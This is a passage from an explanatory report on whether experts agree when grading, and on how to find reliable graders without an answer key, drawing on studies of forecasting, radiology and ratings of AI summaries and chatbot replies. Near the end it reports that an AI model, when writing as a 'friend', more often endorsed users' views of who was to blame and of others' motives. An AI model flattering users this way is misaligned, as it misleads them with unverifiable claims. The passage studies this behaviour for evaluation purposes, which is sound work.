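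They concluded, as Larrick and Feiler later did, that skilled intuition depends on a predictable environment and on long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could spot babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how, but when researchers questioned them about particular cases, they identified real signs of infection, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. A stock trader has no comparable signs to learn, because if public information could predict a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

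These conditions should also bring specialists together, since people who learn from the same regularities should end up relying on the same cues. We can estimate how closely. Suppose two specialists learn separately to predict an outcome from k unrelated cues, each from their own n past cases. They learn as much as those cases allow and apply it with perfect consistency. If P is the highest correlation with the outcome that anyone could achieve using those cues, the specialists' predictions will correlate with each other at roughly

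P² / (P² + k(1 − P²)/n)

The term k(1 − P²)/n represents the false lessons that each specialist has drawn from coincidences in their own cases. It shrinks as they see more cases or as outcomes become more predictable. With five cues, the formula gives:

| Best possible accuracy (P) | Past cases each has learned from | Agreement | Accuracy of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
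| 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Specialists in a predictable field agree closely after only 100 cases. Where outcomes are almost random, as in the bottom row, each specialist has mainly learned coincidences, and they agree on very little. But when P is 0.3 and each has seen 1,000 cases, they agree almost perfectly while predicting poorly, because they have found the same weak cues and are wrong about the same cases. Experience can therefore increase agreement even when there is little to learn.

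Specialists can also all learn the same mistake from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, and so infected them. Any colleagues with the same habit would have seen their hunches confirmed too. Larrick and Feiler describe a similar problem among shop managers. A manager who sells out of a product learns that demand was higher than expected but not by how much, whereas one with stock left over knows the exact shortfall. Managers who get this feedback come to underestimate average demand, even when they have relevant training and are paid to be accurate.

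Specialists can learn from other people's cases as well as their own. Medical students, for example, start from the results of thousands of past studies. This gives them far more evidence than anyone could gather alone, but also the same mistakes. Larrick and Feiler point out that doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries, and that much of the financial industry relied on a single formula for how investments' risks were related, which didn't account for how mortgage failures spread.

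Decision aids have a similar effect. Two people who enter the same figures into the same formula will get the same answer, even if the formula predicts poorly. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas or other mechanical methods outperformed human judgment in 63, did about as well in 65 and did worse in 8. They add that the formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians. Giving clinicians a formula could improve their accuracy a little and their agreement a great deal.

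### Why competent specialists still disagree

Mumpower and Stewart (1996), in *Expert Judgement and Expert Disagreement*, asked why experts who are competent, honest and disinterested still disagree. They suggested that experts may define the problem differently, have different information, or organise that information by different principles. They thought researchers knew little about how to treat such disagreements, so the remedies below are inferences.

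Specialists can seem to disagree when they are using different definitions. *Why Do Experts Disagree?* (Deroover, Knight and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one source that calls coffee bad for the heart and another that credits it with preventing type 2 diabetes. Both could be right, but they seem to conflict to someone deciding whether to drink coffee. A person collecting expert opinions could ask for separate ratings of the two effects. Similarly, graders can be given more exact criteria, such as the definitions that settled many of the retina specialists' disagreements.

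Specialists can disagree because they have different information. Two biologists who estimate an animal population from different surveys may agree more closely once they have both surveys. But if one survey is misleading, sharing it would affect both estimates. One way to address this is to collect independent estimates first, then share the surveys and ask again.

Specialists may disagree because they approach the same material with different organising principles. Two lawyers can answer the same question about the same contract, but one may start from the exact wording and the other from what the parties were trying to achieve. Giving them more documents may not help. If later court decisions show which approach predicts rulings better, the lawyers can learn from them. Without such decisions, a firm could still get agreement by training both lawyers in one approach, but it wouldn't know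 whether it had chosen the better one.

If experts share all three and still disagree, they are probably giving the cues different weights or applying their weights inconsistently. Averaging repeated scores helps with inconsistency, as it would for the grain inspectors. Deroover and colleagues used expert interviews and earlier research to identify ten causes of disagreement, which also include differences in competence and personal interests. An evaluator shouldn't rule these out just because her graders have good credentials.

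### How well the theory fits the evidence

According to Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau first sorted professions into two groups by how well their members performed, then looked for features that separated the groups. His list of features was therefore bound to fit those professions fairly well, and we need other evidence to test it.

Agreement figures from different fields partly support Shanteau's account. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, whom he listed as performing poorly, agree least. But livestock judges and grain inspectors, whom he listed as performing well, agree no better on average than auditors and pathologists, whose professions (auditing and medicine) are on both lists.

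Livestock judges fit Shanteau's list worst. A gilt in a photograph doesn't change, the judge rates one animal after another, and the rating can be split into characteristics such as weight and length. Yet the judges agreed only modestly. One possible reason, based on Kahneman and Klein's conditions, is that a judge at a show may never find out how an animal's litters turned out. Breeders with different aims also want different outcomes. This explanation is plausible, but it comes after the fact. Shanteau's list has ten features and no rule for weighing them, so a defender can nearly always find one that explains a case that doesn't fit.

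Weather forecasting fits poorly in the opposite way, since the weather changes constantly but forecasters agree with each other more than any other group in the table. Stewart and colleagues found that the forecasts were also highly accurate, and better than those of a forecasting model then in operational use. Forecasters usually learn within a day whether they were right. If the weather is predictable enough and feedback is that fast, its constant change seems to matter little.

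Comparisons within a profession are more informative because its members have had similar training. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers only some of a professional's tasks, and they think it is the norm. For example, weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Auditors may judge figures such as unpaid customer bills well but be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, although Kahneman and Klein's source for this is a personal communication from Shanteau.

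Both examples concern accuracy, but Larrick and Feiler offer one that also concerns agreement. Financial analysts tend to agree widely on what a company's shares should cost, but they can't reliably predict how the price will change. They agree largely because they use a simple rule, which is to apply the market's current price-to-earnings ratio. Analysts who follow it will agree, but only because they define the right price by what other investors pay. If the whole market is overvalued, they will all overvalue the company.

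A stronger test would keep the specialists and the range of items the same and change one feature at a time. Spence and Brucks partly did this by varying how structured their problem was. To test agreement, a researcher could give feedback to a randomly chosen half of a group of graders and see whether those graders' scores moved closer together than the others' did.

### Predictions for four grading tasks

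The predictions below are inferences from the task features, leaving out Shanteau's item about agreement. They concern how much specialists would agree with one another, which may be no more than other people would.

| Task | Is there an objective check? | Do graders learn whether they were right? | Predicted agreement (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a proof | Yes, for each step | Sometimes, if someone finds a gap | Moderate at first, very high after discussion |
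| Marking code against tests | Yes, the tests | The result is immediate | Nearly perfect |
| Judging a legal memo | For some parts | Rarely, and often years later | High on citations, moderate overall |
| Judging a reply to a person in distress | For a few details | Almost never | Low overall |

Errors in a long proof can be hard to find but easy to recognise once someone points them out. Kahneman and Klein describe a word puzzle that works the same way. Few people can quickly find a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone accepts "sky" when they hear it. Suppose two mathematicians work independently and each has a 60% chance of spotting the error in a flawed proof. They will give the same verdict on 52% of flawed proofs. If they then compare notes, and either can convince the other by showing the error, they will agree on all of them and be right about 84%. In the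 other 16%, both have missed the error and agree that the proof is sound. They might still disagree about whether a small gap matters, since that depends on how much detail a proof needs.

When graders mark code against tests, the tests are a decision aid that determines nearly all of the grade. Two people who run the same tests on the same program should get the same results, unless the program's behavior varies between runs. Specialists should therefore agree no more than anyone else who can follow the instructions. If the tests miss a bug, everyone will pass the faulty program. Specialist knowledge matters more when someone has to write the tests, or when graders score qualities that tests don't measure, such as how easy the code is to maintain.

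Lawyers can look up whether a case cited in a legal memo exists and supports the point, so they should agree closely about that. They should agree less about whether the advice is sound, which depends partly on how a court or an opponent would behave. They also get little feedback, because most advice never reaches a court, and a client who settles doesn't find out what would have happened at trial. If Spence and Brucks were right that experts have the largest advantage on moderately structured problems, the gap between specialists and novices should be wider in judging legal memos than in marking code.

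When graders judge a reply to a person in distress, the text stays the same, but they are trying to judge its effect on someone they will never meet. Shanteau lists both psychiatrists and clinical psychologists among the professions that perform poorly. Graders should agree well on details such as whether the reply gives a crisis line's number, and much less on whether the reply is good. The three psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies did agree poorly overall, but that result was already known, so it can't count as a successful prediction.

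A better test would be to tell psychiatrists how each person was doing a week later and see whether the psychiatrists' scores converged. The scores might converge slowly, because one reply probably has little effect on how someone feels a week later. If the best possible accuracy were 0.1, the earlier formula implies that each psychiatrist would need about 1,000 follow-ups before their predictions correlated with one another at 0.67, and each one's accuracy would still be only 0.08.

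## Can good graders be found without an answer key?

An evaluator without an answer key can separate some good graders from bad ones, but only by making assumptions about them. She can have each person grade the same items twice, and assume that someone who scores consistently and distinguishes between the items is responding to what matters. Or she can compare each person with the rest of the panel, and assume that the panel is right more often than not. Researchers have tried both approaches on tasks whose answers they knew, so we can check these assumptions.

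### The CWS index

Weiss and Shanteau's CWS index divides the variation in a grader's scores across different items by the variation in the grader's repeated scores for the same item. The C stands for the statistician William Cochran, who had earlier proposed a similar ratio for comparing response instruments.

Suppose a grader scores three answers from 1 to 10 and scores them again a month later. The first answer gets 8 both times, the second gets 5 and then 6, and the third gets 2 both times. The calculation has four steps:

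1. Average the two scores for each answer, which gives 8, 5.5 and 2. The average of all six scores is 5.17.
2. Square the distance of each answer's average from 5.17 and add the squares, which gives 18.17. Multiply by 2, because each answer has two scores, and divide by 2, which is one less than the number of answers. The result, 18.17, is the mean square between items.
3. Square the distance of each score from its own answer's average. Only the second answer contributes anything, and the sum is 0.5. Divide by 3, because each of the three answers has one repeat. The result, 0.17, is the mean square within repeats.
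4. Divide the mean square between items by the mean square within repeats. The index is 109.

Another grader gives the same answers 6 and 4, 5 and 7, and 4 and 5. These scores also average 5.17, but the mean square between items is only 1.17 and the mean square within repeats is 1.5, so the index is about 0.8. A grader scoring at random would get an index below 0.9 about half the time, so there is no evidence here that this grader can tell the answers apart.

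Three answers are too few for a real test. A random scorer would get an index above 9.5 about once in 20 tries. With 30 answers graded twice, the same scorer would exceed 1.9 about as rarely. (Both figures assume that the random scores follow a bell curve.)

When a grader scores everything twice, the index contains the same information as an intraclass correlation calculated from that one person's scores:

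ICC = (CWS − 1) / (CWS + 1)

An index of 109 corresponds to an ICC of 0.98. The livestock judges' self-consistency of 0.96 would give each of them an index of about 49, if their ratings were no higher or more spread out the second time. But a high index doesn't show that a grader has the right standard.

Suppose the best of the three answers is the shortest and the worst is the longest. A grader who rewards only length gives the best answer 2 both times, the middle one 5 and 6, and the worst one 8 both times. These are the first grader's scores in reverse, so the index is again 109. Weiss and colleagues accept that the index can't detect someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature, and say that an analyst needs knowledge of the field to choose the right thing to measure. The evaluator could catch this grader by using answers of equal length, which the grader couldn't tell apart.

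The index can also be too harsh. In the earlier table of five graders, Eva's index is only 0.67, although the averages of her scores were exactly right. The index is infinite for Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev because they all repeated their scores exactly, which makes the bottom of the ratio zero, yet Ana was two points off on every answer.

Weiss and colleagues cite several studies in which the index behaved as a measure of skill should. In simulated air traffic control, it fell when researchers added planes and rose with training, and it kept rising after the number of accidents had stopped falling. Professional ergonomists who judged workers' risk of arm and hand disorders scored higher than ergonomics students or members of other professions who make such judgments. These results are encouraging, but they compare the index with training and difficulty, and people can also learn to make the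 same errors consistently.

### Decision similarity

Decision similarity is how often a grader's decisions match other graders' decisions on the same items. Measuring it doesn't require any grader to grade the same item twice. In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) worked out when it should reveal who is accurate.

Suppose that graders label answers "safe" or "unsafe". If a grader is right with probability pᵢ and a colleague is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, they will match on a share of the items equal to

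pᵢp + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − p)

If we compare two graders, i and j, with the same colleague, the difference between their similarities is

(pⱼ − pᵢ)(2p − 1)

When the colleague is right more than half the time, 2p − 1 is positive, so the more accurate grader matches the colleague more often. For example, a grader who is right 90% of the time matches a colleague who is right 80% of the time on 74% of items, while a grader who is right 60% of the time matches on 56%. If the colleague is right only 40% of the time, the order reverses, with the 90% grader matching on 42% of items and the 60% grader on 48%.

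An evaluator usually doesn't know which grader to trust, so Kurvers and colleagues average each grader's similarity to everyone else on the panel. The same argument then applies as long as the other graders' average accuracy is above 50%. The difference in similarity between better and worse graders shrinks as that average approaches 50%. If the other graders are right 80% of the time, the two graders in the example differ in average similarity by 18 percentage points. If the others are right 55% of the time, the difference is only 3 points, which is easy to miss in a small set of items.

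Real graders' errors are seldom independent, so Kurvers and colleagues also ran simulations in which people's decisions partly followed those of an opinion leader. Similarity still predicted accuracy in nearly every case where average accuracy was above one half, but less strongly when people followed the leader more closely or made fewer decisions.

They then tested the method on four sets of decisions whose outcomes were known. Follow-up had shown which women developed breast cancer, pathologists had examined tissue from the skin lesions, and it was clear which of the forecast events had happened.

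| Task | People | Items | Rank correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Skin cancer in images of lesions | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Geopolitical forecasts | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

Accurate people made similar decisions, while inaccurate people made different mistakes. To test whether similarity could predict accuracy, Kurvers and colleagues chose the people whose decisions were most similar to others' on some of the items and measured their accuracy on the rest. Between 20 and 30 decisions were enough to identify people who did better than average.

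The method is less safe when one label is rare. Only 27 of the 155 mammograms were from women with cancer. Suppose one careless radiologist calls every case healthy, while each of the others correctly classifies 80% of the cancers and 80% of the healthy cases, with independent errors. Any two of the careful radiologists will agree on 68% of cases, but the careless one will agree with each of them on about 70%. The careless radiologist is also right more often, on 83% of cases, because so few women had cancer. The formula is therefore correct about the share of right answers, but a radiologist who never finds a cancer is useless. An evaluator looking for rare unsafe replies has the same problem. Kappa would identify the careless radiologist, because it is zero for anyone who gives every item the same label.

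Similarity also failed to identify the people who were right about the cases that most others got wrong. Those cases are like Koriat's misleading lines, and scoring people by how closely they match others gives them no credit for getting such cases right. Kurvers and colleagues point to a possible remedy, which is to ask people to predict others' answers and then look for answers that are more popular than predicted.

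Suppose 65% of a group think that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 35% correctly say Canberra. Those who choose Sydney expect only 10% of people to say Canberra. Those who choose Canberra know that Sydney is a common mistake, and expect 20% to say Canberra. The average prediction for Canberra is then 13.5%, well below the actual 35%, so the method selects Canberra even though most people chose Sydney. The method depends on the minority knowing that they are in the minority, and each grader also has to predict the others' answers for every item.

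*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 measures of forecasting skill and puts them in five categories, ranked roughly by how closely they relate to accuracy. Measures based on past accuracy came first, comparisons with other forecasters second, and measures of expertise, such as education, publications and self-rated knowledge, last. One of the comparisons with other forecasters, the proxy score, is the squared distance between a person's forecast and the crowd's. A forecast of 51% therefore gets a different score from one of 99%, while decision similarity counts both as "yes". But the proxy score works only if the crowd's forecast is unbiased.

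### A direct comparison

Weiss and colleagues compared the CWS index with closeness to the group's average, a numerical counterpart of decision similarity, in a study of mental arithmetic and golf. The 20 students worked through 64 pairs of numbers at each of three levels of difficulty, and did every problem twice. Each pair disappeared from the screen after a few seconds, so students had to estimate. The 12 golfers each took two rounds of 21 putts at a target 1.2 to 1.5 metres away. Weiss and colleagues calculated the golfers' index from how far the ball rolled, without using the position of the target.

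They ranked participants by average error and compared that ranking with the others:

| Task | Closeness to the group's average | CWS index |
|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Golf putting | 0.89 | 0.68 |

Closeness to the average did better than the CWS index on both tasks. Weiss helped invent the index, so any bias he had would probably have favoured it, which makes the result more convincing. But the samples were small, and a standard test for comparing two correlations from the same people gives a P value of about 0.2 for the gap in arithmetic, so chance could easily have produced that gap.

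The result also depends on what counts as accuracy. Weiss and colleagues ranked the students a second way, by the correlation between their answers and the correct ones. The CWS ranking matched this one at 0.86, and the ranking by closeness to the average matched it at only 0.50. A student whose answers are always 10% too low makes large errors but keeps the problems in the right order, and the CWS index doesn't penalise this. So the index may be the better choice for an evaluator who only needs graders to rank replies correctly. If she needs to know whether a reply passes a fixed mark, comparison with the average is more useful, provided the other graders aren't too harsh or lenient in the same way.

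The index has to be calculated from the same items for every grader. One of the best students had an index of 17 for adding pairs of two-digit numbers and 41 for adding a two-digit number to a three-digit one, even though the second task was harder and the student's average error on it was slightly larger. The index was higher on the second task because the larger sums varied more, which increased the ratio's numerator.

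Both tasks also have correct answers, which everyone was trying to reach. Closeness to the average is harder to defend as a measure of good grading when graders have different standards. If two lenient psychiatrists give a reply a 4 and a strict one gives it a 2, the average is 3.3. The strict psychiatrist is twice as far from the average as the others, but only because the lenient psychiatrists are in the majority.

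### Steady people and clear cases

Arithmetic and putting are very different from professional judgment. Mellers and colleagues studied superforecasters, who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In two surveys, superforecasters, less accurate forecasters and undergraduates read statements that described an event as, for example, "likely" or "almost impossible". They gave the probability they thought each phrase meant, and the lowest and highest probabilities it could plausibly mean.

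The superforecasters distinguished more sharply between the phrases and gave narrower ranges. In the second survey, their range for "almost certain" averaged 20 percentage points, compared with 39 for undergraduates. But they were about as inconsistent as other people in the number they attached to the same phrase when it described different events.

Mellers and colleagues combined these measures with tests of logic and probability into a single score, which correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other. Because the score includes those tests, we can't tell how much consistency and discrimination contributed. Nobody judged the same statement twice, so this wasn't a test of the CWS index. Narrow ranges can also reflect overconfidence, as they did among the experts in Spence's study. Still, the results suggest that people who are accurate at one task tend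 to discriminate well in another, which gives some support to the idea behind the index.

A grader's steadiness also depends on the items. When 102 radiologists judged some mammograms twice, three to nine months apart, they typically changed their verdict on about one in five. Thirteen chiropractors and radiologists who read 300 X-rays of the lower spine twice changed their verdict on about one in eight. In both groups, readers were more likely to change their verdict on cases about which their colleagues disagreed. The rate of changed verdicts varied much more from case to case than from reader to reader.

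A simple model shows why this should happen. Suppose anyone who reads a particular mammogram has a 90% chance of calling it clear. Two radiologists will then agree about it 82% of the time, and one radiologist who reads it twice will give the same verdict 82% of the time. If the chance is 60%, both figures fall to 52%. The calculation is the same whether or not "clear" is correct. The radiologists did tend to repeat verdicts that most of their colleagues shared, even when those verdicts were wrong.

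Self-consistency and agreement are therefore not always separate pieces of evidence, because both may have a single cause, such as a feature of the reply that points every grader toward the same score. The model can't explain everything, since it treats all graders as alike, and the livestock judges clearly were not.

### Cultural consensus theory

Decision similarity counts everyone on the panel equally, although some graders are better guides than others. Cultural consensus theory tries to correct this by giving more weight to people with higher estimated competence. As Kurvers and colleagues summarise it, the theory uses the agreement among people who answered the same questions to estimate together each person's competence, any tendency to favour certain responses, and the "culturally correct" answers.

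One way to find good graders without an answer key is to start with the majority's answers and estimate each grader's accuracy from them. The analyst then works out the answers again, giving more weight to the graders who seem more accurate. This may change some answers, and therefore the accuracy estimates, so the analyst repeats the process until nothing changes.

The weights can let one grader overrule two. Suppose a grader who seems to be right 90% of the time labels a reply "safe", and two who each seem to be right 60% of the time label it "unsafe". If their errors are independent and both labels are equally common, the first grader's label alone puts the odds in favour of "safe" at 9 to 1. Each of the other two labels divides those odds by 1.5, leaving 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the reply is safe.

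But the 90% figure came from agreement with other people. If most of the panel shares an error, the people who make it most reliably will appear to be the most competent, and giving their answers more weight will make the result worse. The method is also "cultural" in that it suits a researcher who wants to know what a community believes, since the shared answer is then right by definition. An evaluator who wants to know whether medical advice is safe needs more than the community's opinion.

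### The competent minority

The more serious problem for all these comparisons is that the best graders may be a minority. In *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests*, Barchard and Russell (2006) examined tests in which people identify, for example, the emotion a face shows. Experts disagree about many such items, so test developers often build the answer key from a large group's responses.

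If 60% of the group call a face sad, 20% scared, 15% angry and 5% happy, mode scoring gives "sad" 1 point and every other answer 0. Proportion scoring gives each answer the share of people who chose it, so "sad" gets 0.60 and "scared" 0.20.

Barchard and Russell showed that mode scoring is biased against smaller groups. If a small group's most common answer differs from a large group's, the large group's answer usually becomes the key. The small group then scores lower than it would have on its own key, while the large group loses nothing. They call this result absurd when the small group consists of experts, and conclude that nobody should use mode scoring to make decisions about individuals or groups.

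Proportion scoring doesn't necessarily have this bias. In one of their examples, half of a group choose answer A, a quarter choose B, and the rest split evenly between C and D. The group averages 0.34 when scored against its own answers and 0.35 when scored against another group, of whom 40% chose A and 60% chose B. It scores lower on its most common answer but gains enough on its second choice to make up the difference.

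The protection disappears when groups are sharply divided. Suppose 10 specialists and 90 crowd workers label the same reply. Nine specialists call it unsafe and 80 crowd workers call it safe, so 81 of the 100 labels are "safe". Mode scoring gives the specialists an average of 0.10 and the crowd workers 0.89. Proportion scoring narrows the gap, but the averages are still 0.25 and 0.74.

Decision similarity has the same weakness. Suppose the specialists grade 90% of a set of difficult replies correctly and the crowd workers 40%, with independent errors. On average, a specialist will match the other graders on 46% of replies and a crowd worker on 51%. An evaluator who kept the graders with the highest similarity would dismiss the specialists. She could at least spot the problem in the full set of comparisons, because the specialists would agree with one another on 82% of the replies.

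She could instead score each group against its own members, but this assumes the groups are equally good, which is what she is trying to find out. Or she could build the key from specialists alone. Barchard and Russell consider this promising in principle, but she would have to know who the specialists are, and the key could also penalise any minority among them. She might need many specialists too, since Barchard and Russell suggest about 100 for a ten-item scale, although researchers had found very promising results with 21 experts on a longer test.

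### What each measure needs

| Measure | What the evaluator needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| CWS index | The same varied items for every grader, scored at least twice, without graders remembering their first scores | A grader consistently rewards something irrelevant, or the items barely differ |
| Decision similarity | Yes-or-no labels from several graders on 20 to 30 shared items, with average accuracy above one half | Most graders are wrong, or one label is rare |
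| Closeness to the group's average | Numerical scores from several graders on the same items | Graders share a bias or have different standards |
| Cultural consensus theory | One set of right answers for everyone, and enough shared items to estimate each grader's competence | Many graders share an error, or groups of graders have different standards |
| Proportion scoring | Responses to each item from a large group | A small group of better graders disagrees sharply with the rest |

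The CWS index fails for different reasons from the other measures, so an evaluator can learn more by using it alongside one of them. If a grader's index is close to 1, the scores are mostly noise, whether or not the rest of the panel agrees with them. The evaluator can replace that grader, or average several rounds of the grader's scores, without any risk of punishing a well-founded minority opinion. A grader with a high index who disagrees with everyone else could be right, as Carla was when Ana and Ben were wrong, or could be giving high scores to long answers. The scores alone can't show which, so the evaluator will have to read some of the disputed answers and ask the grader to explain the scores.

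## Do experts agree more than lay people about AI outputs?

Experts have usually agreed more with one another than lay graders have when both judged the same material, but the gap depends on what they were judging. In one benchmark, experts agreed far more than crowd workers about whether a summary got its facts right, but less about whether it covered the right points. Other studies measured agreement only among experts, so they don't show whether expertise increased agreement.

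### News summaries

SummEval, a benchmark from 2021, contains 1,700 machine-written summaries of articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria: coherence (whether the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency (whether the sentences are well written) and relevance (whether the summary covers the main points without padding). The models that wrote them are long out of date, but the scores are still useful because both groups scored every summary.

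In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) calculated Krippendorff's alpha separately for experts and crowd workers who graded summaries of articles. The experts' alpha was 0.80 for consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance, their lowest. The crowd workers' alpha was between 0.48 and 0.51 on all four criteria. The experts' agreement may have varied more because experts agree most when they can check their answers. Graders can look up a doubtful fact in the article, but they have to judge for themselves which of its points matter most.

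The experts didn't agree this well at first. SummEval originally reported a kappa of 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts, whose kappa rose to 0.71 after a second round of scoring. The alphas probably describe the second-round scores, because the experts' alphas for consistency and fluency are well above their first-round kappa. The crowd workers' alphas are almost the same as their kappa, which suggests that the two coefficients give similar results here.

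The benchmark may therefore compare experts who had two rounds with crowd workers who, as far as Haldar and Hockenmaier report, had one. The experts' agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71, which could be because they corrected their own mistakes or because they moved toward their colleagues' scores. Either way, their training alone did not make them agree more than the crowd.

Experts and crowd workers barely agreed with each other. The highest alpha between the two groups was 0.25, for relevance. If both groups had applied the same standard for consistency, with an alpha of 0.80 among the experts and about 0.50 among the crowd workers, an expert and a crowd worker should have agreed at about √(0.80 × 0.50), or 0.63. This estimate is approximate because the formula is for correlations, and alpha also falls if one group is harsher. The actual figure was below 0.25, so random error can't explain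 most of the gap.

The crowd workers also agreed equally well on four different questions, which is odd. They may have formed a single impression of each summary and used it to answer all four. Haldar and Hockenmaier take the equal agreement as a sign that crowd workers understood the task less well. Correlating each worker's scores across the four criteria would help test the first explanation, because a worker relying on a single impression would give nearly identical scores.

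Developers often ask graders a simpler question: which of two chatbots' answers do they prefer? In MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-part conversations, Haldar and Hockenmaier found 761 comparisons on which at least two people had voted. The voters' alpha was 0.48, although their votes matched the majority 83% of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier attribute the difference to chance agreement, which alpha removes. The 83% is also inflated if each person's own vote counts toward the majority. Haldar and Hockenmaier did not report separate figures for experts and crowd workers, so the result doesn't show whether experts agree more about which chatbot is better.

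### Empathy in conversations

Kumar and colleagues studied conversations in which people, not AI systems, gave support, but the study's 21 questions about empathy closely resemble the ones developers ask about chatbots. The questions came from four rating schemes, each applied to 50 conversations. The three experts were communication scholars who co-authored the paper. One had trained with another, which may have brought their standards closer together.

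The experts agreed most about things a reader can point to in the text. For some of the questions, the table gives the median weighted kappa between pairs of experts and the kappa between the experts' median score and the crowd's.

| What graders judged | Experts with one another | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Explores the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.51 |
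| Shifts the focus to the supporter | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Validates the person's emotions | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Communicates an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Is easy to understand | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Kumar and colleagues suggest that agreement falls when graders have to guess at what the supporter intended or how the other person felt. That doesn't explain the low agreement figure for whether a reply was easy to understand. Perhaps nearly all the replies were easy to understand, which left few differences for the experts to agree on.

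The last column measures how well the crowd matched the experts, not how well crowd workers matched one another. In one of the four schemes, only one crowd worker rated each conversation, so nobody could calculate agreement within the crowd. The comparison somewhat favors the crowd, because it uses the median of three experts' scores, which contains less random error than one expert's scores. Even so, the experts agreed with one another more than the crowd agreed with them on 17 of the 21 questions. Across all the questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts.

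Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and some saw support where the experts saw the opposite. One supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the other person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowd worker agreed, but three others thought the supporter was validating the person's emotions, encouraging them to say more or showing understanding.

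In 48% of the conversations that the experts judged dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The 48% overstates how often individual crowd workers differed from the experts, because it counts a conversation if even one worker did. These conversations had a median of three crowd ratings, and if each of three workers had a one in five chance of seeing validation or understanding, the figure would be about 49%.

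In only one of the four sets of conversations had the people who received the support reported how the replies made them feel. On six of the nine questions in that set, the crowd's ratings matched these reports with a median kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the experts. A person's own report is about the best evidence we can get of whether a reply made them feel understood. By that standard, the experts were less accurate than the crowd, even though they agreed well with one another.

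Kumar and colleagues offer a different explanation: the recipients and the crowd workers may both have rated generously to be polite. Weighted kappa penalises differences in severity, so shared generosity would bring the two groups' scores closer even if they disagreed about which replies were best. A correlation would better show whether the crowd knew what helped.

### Comfort and endorsement

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared how experts and lay people graded replies by the AI model GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model wrote three replies to each post: one without special instructions, one as a close friend and one as a therapist. Graders looked for three behaviours. A reply soothes if it comforts the person, reframes if it offers another way to see the situation, and endorses if it treats the person's view of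 who is to blame, or of other people's motives, as correct. For example, "They clearly don't respect you" is an endorsement because it states as fact what other people think, which the model cannot verify.

The experts were two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme, who scored 60 replies. The lay graders were 94 American adults recruited online. They scored the same 60 replies plus 30 more, with about three people scoring each reply.

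| Behaviour | Agreement between experts | Agreement between lay graders | Lay average with expert average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The first and third columns are weighted kappas and the second contains ICCs. They can reasonably be compared because this kind of kappa behaves much like an ICC that counts differences in severity as error. The experts agreed more than the lay graders on all three behaviours, most clearly on soothing. For endorsing, the confidence intervals overlap (0.04 to 0.64 for experts, −0.01 to 0.19 for lay graders).

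The lay graders' problem with endorsing seems to have been random error more than a different standard. By the formula for pooled ratings, the average of three lay graders would have a reliability of about 0.21 on this behaviour, and the average of two experts about 0.57. If both groups used the same standard, their averages should correlate at √(0.21 × 0.57), or about 0.34, and they correlated at 0.41. For soothing and reframing, the same calculation gives 0.70 and 0.66, but the actual correlations were only 0.53 and 0.51, so the two groups probably did use somewhat different standards for those behaviours. These estimates are rough because they are based on 60 replies.

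The average endorsing score from about 15 lay graders would be as reliable as the average from the two experts. The number of graders needed is uncertain, though, because the confidence interval for the lay graders' ICC includes zero. If their true ICC were 0.02 instead of 0.08, matching the experts would take about 65 lay graders.

With only three lay graders per reply, the lay majority missed many endorsements. Both experts marked the same 30 instances of endorsing, and the lay majority caught 18 of them (60%), compared with 86% of the agreed instances of soothing and 67% of reframing. False alarms were less of a problem for endorsing. When both experts said that a kind of endorsement was absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time.

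Asking lay graders for an overall verdict would have revealed even less. Across all of the roughly 9,000 replies, the model endorsed the person's view more often when it wrote as a friend than when it wrote as a therapist. Yet lay graders rated the friend's replies 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, a difference so small that Chi and colleagues treated the two as equivalent. A developer who measured only helpfulness wouldn't know that the friend version took the user's side more often.

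### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study agreed much less than the experts in the other studies. The researchers wrote prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and ADHD, and varied how serious each problem was and how openly the user described it. Four models each answered 90 prompts. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the scales and practising together, then separately scored all 360 replies on eight factors without knowing which model had written each one.

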